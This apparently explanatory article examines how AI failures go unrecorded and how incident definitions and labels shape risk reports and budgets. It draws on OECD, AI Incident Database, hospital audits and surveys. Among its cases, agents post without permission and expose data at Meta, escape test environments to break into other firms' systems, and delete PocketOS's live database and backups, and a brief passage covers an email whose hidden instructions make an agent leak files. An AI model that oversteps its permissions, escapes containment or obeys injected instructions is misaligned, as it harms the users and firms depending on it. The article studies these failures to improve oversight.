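# Underreporting of AI incidents: how classification shapes risk reports and investment

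## AI failures, incidents and the path from an event to a budget

Underreporting of AI incidents is the gap between the number of harmful AI failures and the number recorded as incidents. Companies that build or use AI systems decide largely by their own rules which failures count, how serious each one is and who hears about it. Executives, regulators and investors then see the totals, which influence how much money goes into preventing future failures. Some failures are left out because nobody notices or reports them. Others are left out because of incident classification, the rules for deciding whether an event is an incident, what kind it is and who handles it. Under those rules, the same event can be recorded as an AI incident, a software bug, a customer complaint or an idea for a new product.

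### Three failures

In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI coding assistant made by the start-up Anysphere, found that switching between devices logged them out. Those who wrote to customer support received an email from "Sam", a bot, which described the logouts as "expected behavior" under a new login policy that did not exist. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that the story spread quickly among developers, some users said they were cancelling their subscriptions, and the cofounder Michael Truell apologised on Reddit. The invented policy is an example of a hallucinated feature, a nonexistent product function, policy or option that an AI system describes to a user as real.

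In the second, older case, the customer-service chatbot of the parcel firm DPD swore at a customer and wrote poems disparaging the company in January 2024. The customer, a London musician named Ashley Beauchamp, was looking for a missing parcel and had started testing what the bot would do. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, runs a monitor that collects news reports of such events. Its entry, *DPD AI Chatbot Disabled After Swearing and Criticism* (2024), attributes the behaviour to a software update, and DPD switched the bot off. Inappropriate output of this kind (text, images or speech that are offensive, dangerous or unfit for their setting) still occurs. CX Foundation (2026), a site about customer service, describes how Olive, the assistant of the supermarket chain Woolworths, began mentioning its "mother" to shoppers unprompted after the company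 tried to make it more personable.

The third incident happened inside Meta in March 2026. An engineer used an internal AI agent, a program that can take actions as well as answer questions, to analyse a technical question a colleague had posted on a company forum. The agent posted an answer to the forum without authorisation. A second employee followed the advice, and for nearly two hours staff without clearance could access systems holding sensitive company and user data. According to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*, the company rated the incident Sev 1, its second-highest severity level, and a spokesperson said that no user data was misused.

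People sometimes file a case like Meta's under "unsanctioned tool use", a phrase that covers two different problems. One is unauthorised agent action, where an AI agent uses a tool, account or system in a way nobody permitted, as happened at Meta. The other is unapproved AI use, often called shadow AI, where staff use AI tools that their organisation has not authorised. A salesperson who pastes a client's contract into a personal chatbot account is using shadow AI, even if the chatbot works perfectly. The two problems need different remedies, since tighter limits on an agent's permissions do not stop staff from using private accounts. They can also occur together, as when an employee installs an unapproved agent and it deletes a shared folder. A figure for "unsanctioned tool use" is therefore hard to act on unless its compilers say what they counted.

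### Incident, hazard and near miss

"AI failure" is the broadest term here, covering any event in which an AI system does something it should not, or is used in a way it should not be, whether or not anyone records it. An AI incident is a failure that is counted under a particular scheme, so the meaning of "incident" depends on the scheme.

The most widely used definition comes from the OECD. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, describe an AI incident as an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of four harms:

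- injury to people or damage to their health, including their mental health
- disruption to the management and operation of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard is an event of the same kind that could plausibly lead to an AI incident but has not yet caused any of the four harms. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) keeps both definitions and lists 29 items of information for incident reports.

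In the notes to the 2024 definitions, Perset and Aranda count financial loss and damage to an organisation's reputation as harm to property. The rude poem that DPD's chatbot wrote about the company injured nobody, so without this note the harm would be difficult to identify. With the note, the monitor's entry can cite the damage to DPD's reputation, and the cancelled Cursor subscriptions would qualify too. The notes also allow small incidents to add up to a serious one, which matters to any company that sees the same minor failure thousands of times.

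Near misses, which are failures that could have caused harm but did not because of luck or a late safeguard, count as hazards. Other schemes draw the boundary elsewhere. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compared the main definitions and found that most of those written for policy, including the OECD's and the European Union's legal definition of a serious incident, require that harm has occurred. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue kept by the Responsible AI Collaborative, also accepts "near harm" events. Some failures fall outside all of these definitions. Olive's remarks about its mother were plainly a malfunction, but it is hard to imagine what harm they might have led to.

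Whether an AI failure causes actual harm or only potential harm can depend largely on chance. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* explains that risk depends on both the probability of an event and the severity of its consequences. A single harmless outcome reveals little about either. Suppose an agent exposes confidential files to the wrong staff 20 times a year, and each time there is a 5% chance that somebody misuses them. A company that counts only misuse will record one incident a year on average. In about 36% of years it will record none (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36), although the agent is just as dangerous in those years. A count of all 20 exposures would show the problem every year.

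The example also shows how hard it can be to decide when harm has begun. Meta's spokesperson said there was no evidence that anyone had exploited the access, so under a rule that required misuse, the event would be a near miss. The OECD monitor's entry, *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026), treats the exposure itself as a harm to privacy, which makes the event an incident.

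Two entries under the same scheme can classify one event differently. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environments and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and into a customer's account at the cloud provider Modal Labs. One entry in the monitor, the OECD's *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (2026), classifies the unauthorised access as harm to property. The OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) followed three days later, with the stated reasoning that no direct harm had occurred yet but that harm could plausibly follow.

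Neither entry is an official OECD judgement. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, language models assign the labels from news coverage. They classify the event and then each article about it, and the most common label among the articles becomes the final one. If the models first label an event an incident but classify two of its three articles as describing a hazard, the event becomes a hazard. What journalists emphasise can therefore determine the final label.

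### From the event to the budget

Inside a company, people apply the labels, and they do so at one stage of a longer path. Firms arrange the work differently and often merge steps, but the usual order is this:

1. A failure happens. An AI system gives a customer false information, say, or a member of staff misuses one.
2. Someone notices. This may be a user, a support worker, an engineer reading logs, or an automated monitor that raises an alert. Cursor's customers discovered the false policy and discussed it in public before the company had said anything.
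3. The failure gets a label. Support staff or an engineer choose a category for it, often from a menu in a ticketing system: bug, complaint, security event, AI incident. They may also close the ticket without choosing one.
4. It gets a severity level, a rank that decides how fast and how high the report travels. A security or risk team usually assigns it, as in "Sev 1".
5. The risk team adds up the events of a month or quarter and summarises them for senior management, typically as counts by category and level.
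6. Executives decide what to spend on safeguards, monitoring and staff, and the board approves the larger sums.
7. The spending changes what happens next. Better safeguards reduce later failures, while better monitoring increases the number that people notice.

A failure can drop out at any step from 2 to 5, and people at later steps won't know it happened. The people at step 6 have the most control over money but usually the least contact with the events. For example, an engineer may remember that a particular bot invents refund terms every time a customer mentions a holiday, while the board sees a count of four low-severity AI incidents for the quarter.

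There is little standard practice for steps 3 and 4. Sidhu and colleagues note that there is no common system for classifying AI incidents, which makes it hard to compare how two companies classify theirs, and no widely adopted system for collecting near misses. It is also unclear whether the rules for escalating incidents catch the ones they should. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) tested ten incidents against eight escalation criteria, and its subtitle refers to "systematic under-detection".

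The last step, the budget, affects how many incidents are reported later, which makes the figures hard to interpret. A company that buys better monitoring will probably report more incidents the following year, and one that cuts its monitoring budget will probably report fewer, even if their AI systems haven't changed.

### Recorded share and the causes of a low count

The recorded share is the number of incidents a company recorded divided by the number that occurred, using the same definition of an incident for both. If 100 incidents occurred and the company recorded 20, the recorded share is 20%.

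Three invented companies show why the count alone is a poor guide. Each tells its board that it had 20 AI incidents last year.

| | Company A | Company B | Company C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents that occurred | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| Not noticed or not reported | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| Filed under another name | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Recorded as AI incidents | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Recorded share | 100% | 20% | 20% |

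Company A had few failures. Company B had many, but most went unnoticed or unreported. Company C's staff noticed and wrote down every failure, but filed most of them as bugs, complaints or feature requests. B and C have the same recorded share but need different fixes. B has no trace of its missing events, so it needs to improve its monitoring or make it easier and safer for people to speak up. C already has the evidence and could recover much of it by having someone reread last year's tickets.

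A problem like Company C's occurred publicly at Soundslice, a website that turns pictures of sheet music into playable notation. In *Adding a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists*, Holovaty (2025) recounts finding uploaded screenshots of ChatGPT conversations in the site's error logs, containing guitar tablature typed in plain text. He was "mystified for weeks" until he tried ChatGPT himself and found it was directing people to Soundslice to play this tablature, which the site had never supported. The company decided to "meet the market demand" and built the feature, which had been near the bottom of his list of software to write that year.

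A hallucinated feature went from an error log to a spending decision without first being recorded as an incident. Soundslice reasonably treated it as a product question, since the faulty system belonged to another company. The AI Incident Database lists a blog post about it as an incident report.

Changing the definition can also change the recorded share. Suppose Company B adopts a narrower definition under which only 25 of its 100 events qualify, including all 20 that it recorded. Its recorded share rises from 20% to 80%, although it knows no more about its AI systems than before. Comparing recorded shares between years or companies is therefore useful only if the definition is the same.

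Even with a fixed definition, a change in the count has several possible explanations. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that raw counts mix at least three quantities: how readily people notice and report incidents, how much they use the AI systems, and how often each use does harm. The amount of use is the exposure, the number of chances for something to go wrong. For a company's own records the relation is a simple product:

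recorded incidents = exposure × incidents per use × recorded share

For example, a support bot might handle one million conversations in a year and cause one incident in every 10,000, or 100 in total. With a recorded share of 20%, the company records 20 of them. The next year, the company improves both the bot and its monitoring. Conversations double to two million, the incident rate falls to one in 20,000, and the recorded share rises to 40%. The bot still causes 100 incidents, but the company now records 40. The chart in the board's papers therefore shows incidents doubling, even though the total is unchanged and the rate per conversation has halved.

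A company can usually find its exposure in its usage logs, and it knows how many incidents it recorded, but it has to estimate how many occurred. People outside the company know less about all three. The OECD acknowledges that its monitor, which draws on news reports, probably captures only a subset of the events that happen. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan observe in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) that when developers keep their incident records internal, outsiders cannot analyse them. Company C could find its 80 missing incidents by going back through its tickets, but a regulator or an investor could not tell it apart from Company A.

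## Why many AI failures never enter an organisation's records

Company B, in the example above, lost 80 of its 100 incidents before anyone categorised them. Researchers have a fair idea of where such losses happen, and inspectors have measured how large they can be in hospitals, which have much the same problem.

### Four points where a failure can drop out

Mengesha and colleagues describe the path into a public incident database as a funnel with six filters. Somebody has to detect the harm, attribute it to an AI system, make a record that survives, and disclose that record to someone who reports it. The database then has to capture the report, and the event has to fall within the database's scope. Inside a company, capture and scope depend mostly on which category staff choose. The other four come earlier, and each has a close equivalent in office work.

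An AI failure can go unrecorded because nobody knows that anything went wrong. For example, a customer might ask a retailer's support bot whether her phone's warranty covers water damage. If the bot wrongly says it doesn't and she pays for the repair herself, she has no reason to complain. The conversation looks like a success in the retailer's statistics because she asked one question, got one answer and didn't call a human agent.

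At the attribution filter, people see the damage but don't connect it with AI. Suppose a chatbot makes up a market estimate in a summary, an analyst copies it, and a shop orders far too much stock as a result. The manager blames the analyst for being careless. Similarly, the founder of Soundslice had evidence of ChatGPT's mistake in his error logs for weeks before he understood it.

People may notice an AI failure and still not record it. UNLEASH's opinion article *Psychological safety gaps are quietly breaking workplace AI* (2026) gives the example of an employee who uses a public AI tool to draft a sensitive message about somebody's performance. The tool invents a detail of company policy. She catches the error and rewrites the message but tells no one, so her employer doesn't learn that the tool made a mistake.

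The disclosure filter applies when a failure is recorded but the record stays with the team that made it. A support team might keep a spreadsheet of its bot's wrong answers so that an engineer can adjust the bot's instructions. The spreadsheet meets the team's needs, and nobody thinks to send it to the risk manager who compiles the quarterly figures.

### How the losses multiply

Each filter acts only on the failures that passed the previous one, so the losses compound. The figures below are an invented example that tracks 1,000 AI failures through one company in one year.

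| Filter | Share that gets through | Failures left | Lost here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone notices the failure | 50% | 500 | 500 |
| They recognise it as an AI failure | 60% | 300 | 200 |
| They write it down | 50% | 150 | 150 |
| The record reaches the risk team | 40% | 60 | 90 |

The risk team receives reports of 60 of the 1,000 failures, or 6% (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.06). A manager who checked only one of the four filters might think its losses tolerable.

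Doubling the share that gets through any one filter doubles the number of reports the risk team receives. That number would rise from 60 to 120 if staff noticed every failure instead of half, or if the share of records passed on rose from 40% to 80%. The second change would probably be much cheaper, since those records already exist.

### Which failures get through

The average of 6% covers large differences between kinds of failure. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the events most likely to enter a public database are sudden, dramatic and new, with an obvious AI cause and a victim who speaks English and complains loudly. DPD's swearing chatbot fits this description almost exactly. Bias cases that go to court have a middling chance of being recorded. Slow, diffuse harms have the lowest chance. The paper's example is a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises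 people from certain postcodes. No single claimant can afford to fight it, no journalist covers it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern.

The same paper estimates that in 2025 there were about four million conversations in which a chatbot encouraged a US user's thoughts of suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. Its search of the OECD's monitor for such events found three individual cases, after duplicates and general trend stories were removed. The estimate is rough because it applies OpenAI's published percentages to every other chatbot, and most of those conversations led to no known injury. But even if the estimate were a hundred times too high, there would still have been tens of thousands of such conversations, compared with three cases in the monitor.

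Failures that staff correct themselves also tend to go unrecorded. Writing up a wrong answer takes longer than fixing it, so people just fix it. That is sensible each time, but the errors add up. If 200 employees each spend five minutes a week correcting the same error, the company loses about 17 hours of work a week. It also has 200 near misses a week, any of which could have reached a customer if a tired employee had overlooked the error.

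Suppose 50 of the invented company's 1,000 failures were sudden and dramatic, and each had a 90% chance of getting through each of the four filters. About 33 of them would reach the risk team (50 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 33), so 27 of the team's 60 reports would concern the other 950 failures. Dramatic failures would then make up 5% of all failures but 55% of the reports the risk team received.

### What inspectors found in hospitals

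Measuring how much a reporting system misses requires a second count that doesn't depend on staff reports. The Office of Inspector General (OIG) at the US Department of Health and Human Services has made such a count twice. For the earlier study, it drew a random sample of 780 patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, who left hospital in October 2008. Nurses and medical coders screened the patients' records for possible cases of harm, which physicians then examined. They identified 302 events in which medical care had harmed a patient. OIG asked the hospitals which of these events their incident reporting systems had captured, and received answers about 293.

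HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) found that staff reported about 14% of patient harms, even though all 189 hospitals that replied had a reporting system. Some of these harms did not involve mistakes, so the figure is not the share of errors that staff reported.

The inspectors also asked why staff had not reported events. Hospital administrators thought that for 62% of all events, staff had not thought there was anything to report. Some of these harms followed no obvious error, some were known side effects, and some were common. A further 25% were of a kind that staff usually reported but had not reported this time, perhaps because they were busy or assumed a colleague would. Administrators interviewed at 34 hospitals said they wanted to hear about any harm, but HHS OIG found that none of those hospitals kept a list of events that staff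 had to report. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, a paper on reporting systems for AI, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues warn that broad or ambiguous duties can discourage people from reporting or fill the system with poor reports.

Severity made little difference to whether staff reported an event. They reported only 2 of the 18 events that ended in death or permanent disability and 1 of 17 linked to catheters, but they reported every patient fall. A fall happens at a particular moment, and hospitals train people to report it, whereas an infection develops over days and looks like part of being ill. Some administrators worried that this skewed their safety work towards falls and away from complications such as blood clots. This suggests that whether an AI failure is recorded may depend more on how sudden and familiar it is than on how serious it is.

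Even events that staff had recorded could be hard to trace. Staff had entered 11 of the 40 reported events in specialised departmental systems, which the hospitals' central safety teams generally could not see straight away. In one case, a nurse recorded a pressure ulcer in a wound log, and the safety team learned of it from a month-end summary. When the inspectors asked for the paperwork about two years later, the hospitals could supply the full report for only 19 of the 40 events.

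A follow-up, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, appeared in July 2025 and covered patients who left hospital in October 2018. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that hospitals missed 49% of 266 harm events, and that inspectors could not tell whether hospitals had captured another 16%. Hospitals had definitely captured the remaining 94 events, or about 35%.

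The increase from 14% may not mean that staff became better at reporting, because the two studies measured different things. The earlier study counted only events captured by incident reporting systems, while the later one also included other forms of surveillance. The events captured in the later study most often came to light through reviews of medical records or real-time monitoring of patients.

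The reasons for the gaps had changed little. Staff did not regard 46% of the missed events as harm. Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events* adds that 20% were hard to tell apart from the patient's underlying disease, and that several hospitals required reports only for serious injury or death. Of the 94 events that hospitals did capture, federal or state rules required them to report 15 to outside authorities, but they reported five, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*.

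### When a higher count means a better team

In a 1996 paper, Amy Edmondson, who studies how organisations learn, reported higher counts of medication errors in better-led nursing units, the opposite of what she had expected. According to *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Psych Safety's summary of the paper, trained investigators spent six months looking for drug errors in eight units at two teaching hospitals. They reviewed charts, visited the units daily and collected confidential reports from staff. The counts ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per 1,000 patient days and tended to be higher in units whose members rated their nurse manager's coaching more highly, with a rank correlation of 0.74, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly.

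Edmondson argued that the count depended on both how many errors people made and how willing they were to report them. The correlation with coaching was 0.79 for errors that investigators knew of only because someone had volunteered them. It was 0.31 for errors that also appeared in the charts, and with eight units a correlation that small could easily be chance. If popular managers had simply run careless wards, the charts would probably have shown it more clearly. A second researcher, who had not seen the error counts, ranked the units by how openly people discussed mistakes, and the ranking closely matched the counts, with one exception. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* reports that a nurse in a more punitive unit described feeling "like a two-year-old who had been bad" after making a mistake.

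Edmondson studied only eight units, and she acknowledged that her data could not distinguish how many errors a unit made from how many it detected. She did not show that the open units were safer. Even so, a department that logs 40 AI failures in a quarter may be no worse at using AI than one that logs four, and it may well be the better place to learn what is going wrong.

### From hospital wards to AI systems

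The hospital percentages don't apply to AI, but many of the reasons behind them probably do. An engineer who regards invented citations as a known limitation of language models has about as much reason to report one as a nurse has to report a common side effect. A company that tells staff to "report any AI problem" without giving examples is doing what those 34 hospitals did.

Fear of blame may affect reports of AI errors differently from reports of medical errors. A nurse who reports a drug error is often reporting her own mistake, whereas an employee who spots a bad answer from an approved AI tool can blame the tool, so speaking up should be easier. But if she has already passed the answer on to a client without checking it, reporting it also means admitting her own mistake. If so, companies will hear more readily about errors that staff caught than about errors that did damage, provided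 staff record the ones they catch.

The biggest difference is in how unreported failures could be found. The inspectors could compare hospitals' reports with medical charts, which exist for every patient whether or not anyone reports a harm. Many companies keep logs of their chatbots' conversations, which could serve the same purpose. Software can search all of these logs, so an AI company might catch a larger share of its failures than a hospital does. But a log would record only that the retailer's bot denied the warranty claim, not that the customer then paid for a repair. Outsiders usually can't see the logs, and no one seems to have published a similar comparison for an AI company.

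### What employees say about AI at work

Without audits, the best evidence on AI comes from asking staff. The largest survey, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), covered 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, about 32,000 of them employed. The University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG paid for it, and the university's researchers ran it independently.

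Among employees who used AI at work, 57% admitted to hiding it, by not revealing that they had used AI or by presenting its output as their own. Mistakes caused by AI were reported by 56%, including 25% who answered "rarely" and 31% who answered "sometimes" or more often. Two-thirds had relied on AI output without evaluating it.

These figures are shares of people, not of failures, so someone who made one mistake in a year counts the same as someone who makes one every week. They also don't measure whether people reported their mistakes. Hiding the use of AI is different from hiding an error, but the two are plausibly, if indirectly, linked, since a manager who doesn't know that AI wrote a document is unlikely to attribute an error in it to AI. Gillespie and colleagues think the true figures may be higher, because people tend to understate behaviour that makes them look bad, even in an anonymous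 survey.

A smaller survey asked about reporting directly. The research firm Workplace Intelligence ran it for Writer, a company that sells AI agents to businesses. It surveyed 1,200 senior executives and 1,200 employees between 17 December 2025 and 25 January 2026, according to Workplace Intelligence's *Case Study*. The employees were all non-technical staff who already used AI at work, according to Writer's *Enterprise AI adoption in 2026* (2026), so they don't represent the workforce as a whole.

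HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work* reports that 28% of employees surveyed had seen AI tools produce something dangerously wrong, unethical or biased. Three in ten did not feel safe reporting harmful AI behaviour internally because they feared retaliation. Among executives, 90% believed employees were comfortable raising such concerns.

The 28% who saw a harmful output and the 30% who felt unsafe reporting one can't be combined to estimate how many harmful outputs go unreported, because the published figures don't show how far the two groups overlap. Anywhere from none to all of the people who saw a harmful output might have felt unsafe reporting it, and some who felt unsafe may have reported it anyway. The gap between executives and staff is also smaller than it looks. If 30% of employees feel unsafe, up to 70% feel safe, so an executive who says that employees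 are comfortable could be right about most of them, though the other 30% may include the people with the most to report.

Writer has an interest in the survey results, since companies worried about uncontrolled AI use might buy its product. Fortune (2026) reports that 29% of employees surveyed in the US, the UK and Europe admitted to sabotaging their company's AI strategy. Employees who want AI to fail might exaggerate its faults, so hostility to AI, as well as fear and embarrassment, could distort what management hears.

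### Why unapproved AI use hides its own failures

Unapproved AI use is close to a worst case because it weakens all four filters at once. Automated alerts can't detect failures in an employee's personal chatbot account, which sends nothing to the company's monitoring systems. Colleagues who receive the output don't know that AI produced it. The employee can't report a failure without admitting to breaking the rules, and may be able to erase the evidence instead. UNLEASH describes a worker who uploads internal information to speed up an analysis and then quietly deletes the chat. A sympathetic manager who learns of the failure could get a good employee into trouble by passing it on.

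HRreview reports that 16% of employees in the Writer survey said they used AI tools their employer had explicitly banned, and more than a third of executives admitted they could not fully see or control which AI systems staff used. Two-thirds of executives believed that unapproved tools had already caused a data leak or security breach at their company. This figure reflects executives' suspicions rather than confirmed leaks, and it suggests that many of them don't trust their own records of such incidents.

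Bans on generative AI may do little to prevent its misuse. Gillespie and colleagues found that breaches such as uploading sensitive company information to public AI tools were most common where employers had banned generative AI, at 67% of employees who used AI, compared with 33% where there was no policy. Employers may have introduced bans because staff were already doing this, so the comparison can't show that bans increase breaches, but it does show that a ban is poor evidence that the banned use has stopped.

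Uneven recording can make comparisons between tools misleading. Suppose an approved assistant and a banned chatbot each cause 100 failures a year at the same company. The company records 20 of the assistant's failures, because its use is logged and staff can complain freely, but only 2 of the chatbot's. In the company's records, the chatbot looks ten times safer. A manager who trusted those numbers might restrict the assistant further, and some of its users would then move to the chatbot, where failures would be harder to see.

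## How the choice of category changes the incident count

After an AI failure is recorded, someone has to choose a label for it. The label determines which team receives the report, and a company may pass on only reports with certain labels to the people who compile its AI risk report. The table shows how staff at an invented company could file failures like those at Cursor, DPD and Meta under six different labels.

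| Label | How a failure could get it | Team that receives it | In the AI risk report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product bug | A support bot invents a login policy, and staff add it to the ticket for the login fault that customers asked about | Engineering | No |
| Known model limitation | An engineer sees the invented policy and thinks "language models do that" | The team that runs the bot | No |
| Content complaint | A bot swears at a customer, who complains | Customer service | Only within a total for all complaints |
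| Policy breach | An agent posts on a forum without permission, and a manager blames the employee who was using it | Compliance or human resources | No |
| Security incident | The agent's post leads a colleague to expose confidential data | Security | Sometimes, but often only in the security report |
| AI incident | Any of the above | AI risk | Yes |

A reasonable person could choose any of these labels. The Cursor case involved two failures, since something was logging customers out and the support bot gave them a false explanation. Goldman reports that the company was investigating a bug behind the logouts. eWeek quotes the bot's email, which described a limit of one device per subscription as "a core security feature". If support staff had recorded both failures in one ticket about logouts, an engineer could have fixed the bug and closed the ticket without a separate record of the invented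 policy. The AI Incident Database's page *Cursor AI support bot ("Sam")* lists the bot's answer as an incident in its own right.

Soundslice treated the feature that ChatGPT had hallucinated as a product question. Holovaty considered covering the site with disclaimers about ChatGPT before he built the feature, and he still wondered whether a company should be "developing features in response to misinformation". Once Soundslice could play the tablature, ChatGPT's advice was correct, so the same answer no longer counted as an AI failure, although the AI had not changed. OpenAI could have filed the original error as a known limitation of its model, in which case neither company would have recorded an AI incident.

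### One month, three totals

Suppose the invented company has 1,000 AI failures in a month, and staff record all of them. The percentages below are the share of each kind of failure that did confirmed harm, and the share that did harm or plausibly could have.

| | Failures | Confirmed harm | Confirmed or plausible harm | Root causes of those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated features | 700 | 7 (1%) | 70 (10%) | 5 |
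| Inappropriate outputs | 200 | 10 (5%) | 100 (50%) | 4 |
| Unauthorised agent actions | 100 | 20 (20%) | 100 (100%) | 3 |
| Total | 1,000 | 37 | 270 | 12 |

The company could accurately tell its board that it had 37, 270 or 12 AI incidents, depending on which counting rule it used.

Whether a report counts failures or confirmed harms also affects which problem looks biggest. Hallucinated features make up 70% of the failures but only 19% of the confirmed harms, while unauthorised agent actions make up 10% of the failures and 54% of the confirmed harms. A manager who wants to limit the damage should probably start with the agents, but one who wants to know whether customers can trust the support bot needs to see the 700 failures involving hallucinated features.

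Small differences in how reviewers judge the most common failures can greatly change the total. If reviewers decided that 20% of the hallucinated features could plausibly have done harm, instead of 10%, the count would rise from 270 to 340, an increase nearly twice the number of confirmed harms.

### Actual and potential harm

*Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) reports that two years after the AI Incident Database launched, its review queue had a backlog of reports about possible future harm. At least nine were about Israeli security forces using facial recognition at Palestinian checkpoints. Editors were waiting for a known case in which the system had misidentified a Palestinian, so these reports added nothing to the incident count. One documented mistake would have let the editors open an incident and attach all of them.

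McGregor and colleagues proposed a second tier of "issues", defined as alleged harms that have yet to occur or be detected. They also wanted the tier to let companies disclose first and settle the classification later, in case a law punishes them for failing to disclose incidents.

The database counts some near harms as incidents. In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) tell editors to count a near harm only if something independent of the AI system prevented the damage. If a robot behaves dangerously and a worker cuts the power, editors record a near harm. If the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, they usually don't, because a built-in safeguard worked.

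Suppose the invented company adopted this rule, and automatic checks had stopped 60 of the 80 agent actions that did no confirmed harm. Its count would fall from 270 to 210. That makes sense for a public record of harm, but the count would leave out 60 occasions when an agent started doing something nobody had permitted, and the checks might not stop the next one.

False statements raise a similar problem. Under the guide, a wrong chatbot answer that no one relies on is usually "an issue or product error", and it becomes an incident if a concrete harm follows. An invented login policy would therefore count as an incident if a customer cancelled her subscription over it, but not if she ignored it. The company often doesn't know how the customer reacted, so a count of confirmed harms mostly consists of cases where someone complained.

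### AI fault, human error and misuse

On 24 April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, whose software handles reservations and payments for car-rental businesses. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469*, the agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. While working in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system for testing, it used an access token with broad permissions to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. The volume also held the backups. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that the resulting outage lasted 30 hours and classifies the event as an incident because the harm was "realized, not just potential". Railway later helped PocketOS recover data.

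It is less clear whether the AI was at fault. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, blamed the surrounding systems more than the model's decision. Railway's software let a single command wipe a volume and its backups without confirmation, and the token gave the agent access to the live environment from the test one. A machine-assigned label on the AI Incident Database's page lists the AI as the main cause and classifies the event under "lack of capability or robustness". Someone who read only that label might look for a better model rather than start with the permissions, as Crane's account would suggest.

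A company that counts only the AI's own mistakes could classify a case like this as a configuration error. Suppose reviewers traced 40 of the 100 unauthorised agent actions in the invented month to permissions that an engineer had set too broadly. Moving those 40 out of the AI category would cut the total from 270 to 230 without any change in what the agents did.

Such a rule would exclude many documented cases. In *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?*, Hadan, Hadi Mogavi and colleagues (2025) analysed 202 privacy and ethical incidents from 2023 and 2024. They attributed many to poor organisational decisions and failures to comply with the law. They also found few reports from the AI systems' developers and users, so they probably saw less of what went wrong inside those organisations.

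Atherton and McGregor avoid the question of fault. Their editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. By this test, the PocketOS deletion clearly counts as an AI incident, even if Crane is right about Railway's software. The OECD's reporting framework also allows for mixed causes. Sidhu and colleagues say it lets a reporter name human error, overreliance on the AI or intentional misuse as a cause. A company could also allow for mixed causes by using one field to record whether AI was involved and another to record what went wrong.

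The incident count also depends on whether it includes misuse, in which the AI may have worked exactly as intended. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) sorts the 148 incidents added to the database between May and July 2026 into ten groups. The largest, with 27 incidents, covers scams and impersonation, such as the use of a cloned voice to convince a mother that her daughter has been kidnapped. A voice-cloning tool that produces a convincing voice hasn't malfunctioned. Counting only malfunctions would leave out most of this group.

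The total also depends on how each company involved classifies the deletion. If PocketOS, Railway, Anthropic and Cursor's maker, Anysphere, each reported it, a regulator who added up their reports would count four incidents. If each decided that the main mistake was someone else's and did not report it, the regulator would count none.

### One label or several

Each of the 148 incidents in Atherton's roundup appears in exactly one group. The data exposure at Meta is one of 11 incidents in the group for agents and cybersecurity. It would have fit equally well in the 12-incident group that includes privacy, and anyone who used that group to count privacy incidents would miss it. Atherton presents the groups as an editorial convenience and warns readers not to treat their sizes as measures of how often each harm occurs.

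Companies that allow only one label per ticket face the same difficulty, with larger consequences. Suppose the invented company regards all 100 unauthorised agent actions as security incidents. If each ticket can have only one label, the AI incident count falls from 270 to 170. If staff can apply both labels, the company records 270 AI incidents and 100 security incidents, and adding the two counts gives 370, although only 270 events occurred.

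The security team and the AI team both have good reasons to want these tickets. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian et al., 2026) explains that safety work aims to protect outsiders from the AI system, whereas security work aims to protect the system from malicious outsiders. Security reports therefore need more information about the attacker. If an agent reads an email containing hidden instructions and forwards a client's files to a stranger, the security team would want to know who sent the email, and the AI team would want to know why the agent followed the instructions. If the ticket goes to only one team, the other team's question may never be investigated.

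Sidhu and colleagues see little problem with overlapping classifications. Some schemes sort incidents by cause and others by harm, so a database can use several at once, as the AI Incident Database does. They worry more about inconsistent definitions, because a definition determines what an organisation has to report. A company's risk report should count each event once in the total and list it under every heading that applies.

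### One count per event or per cause

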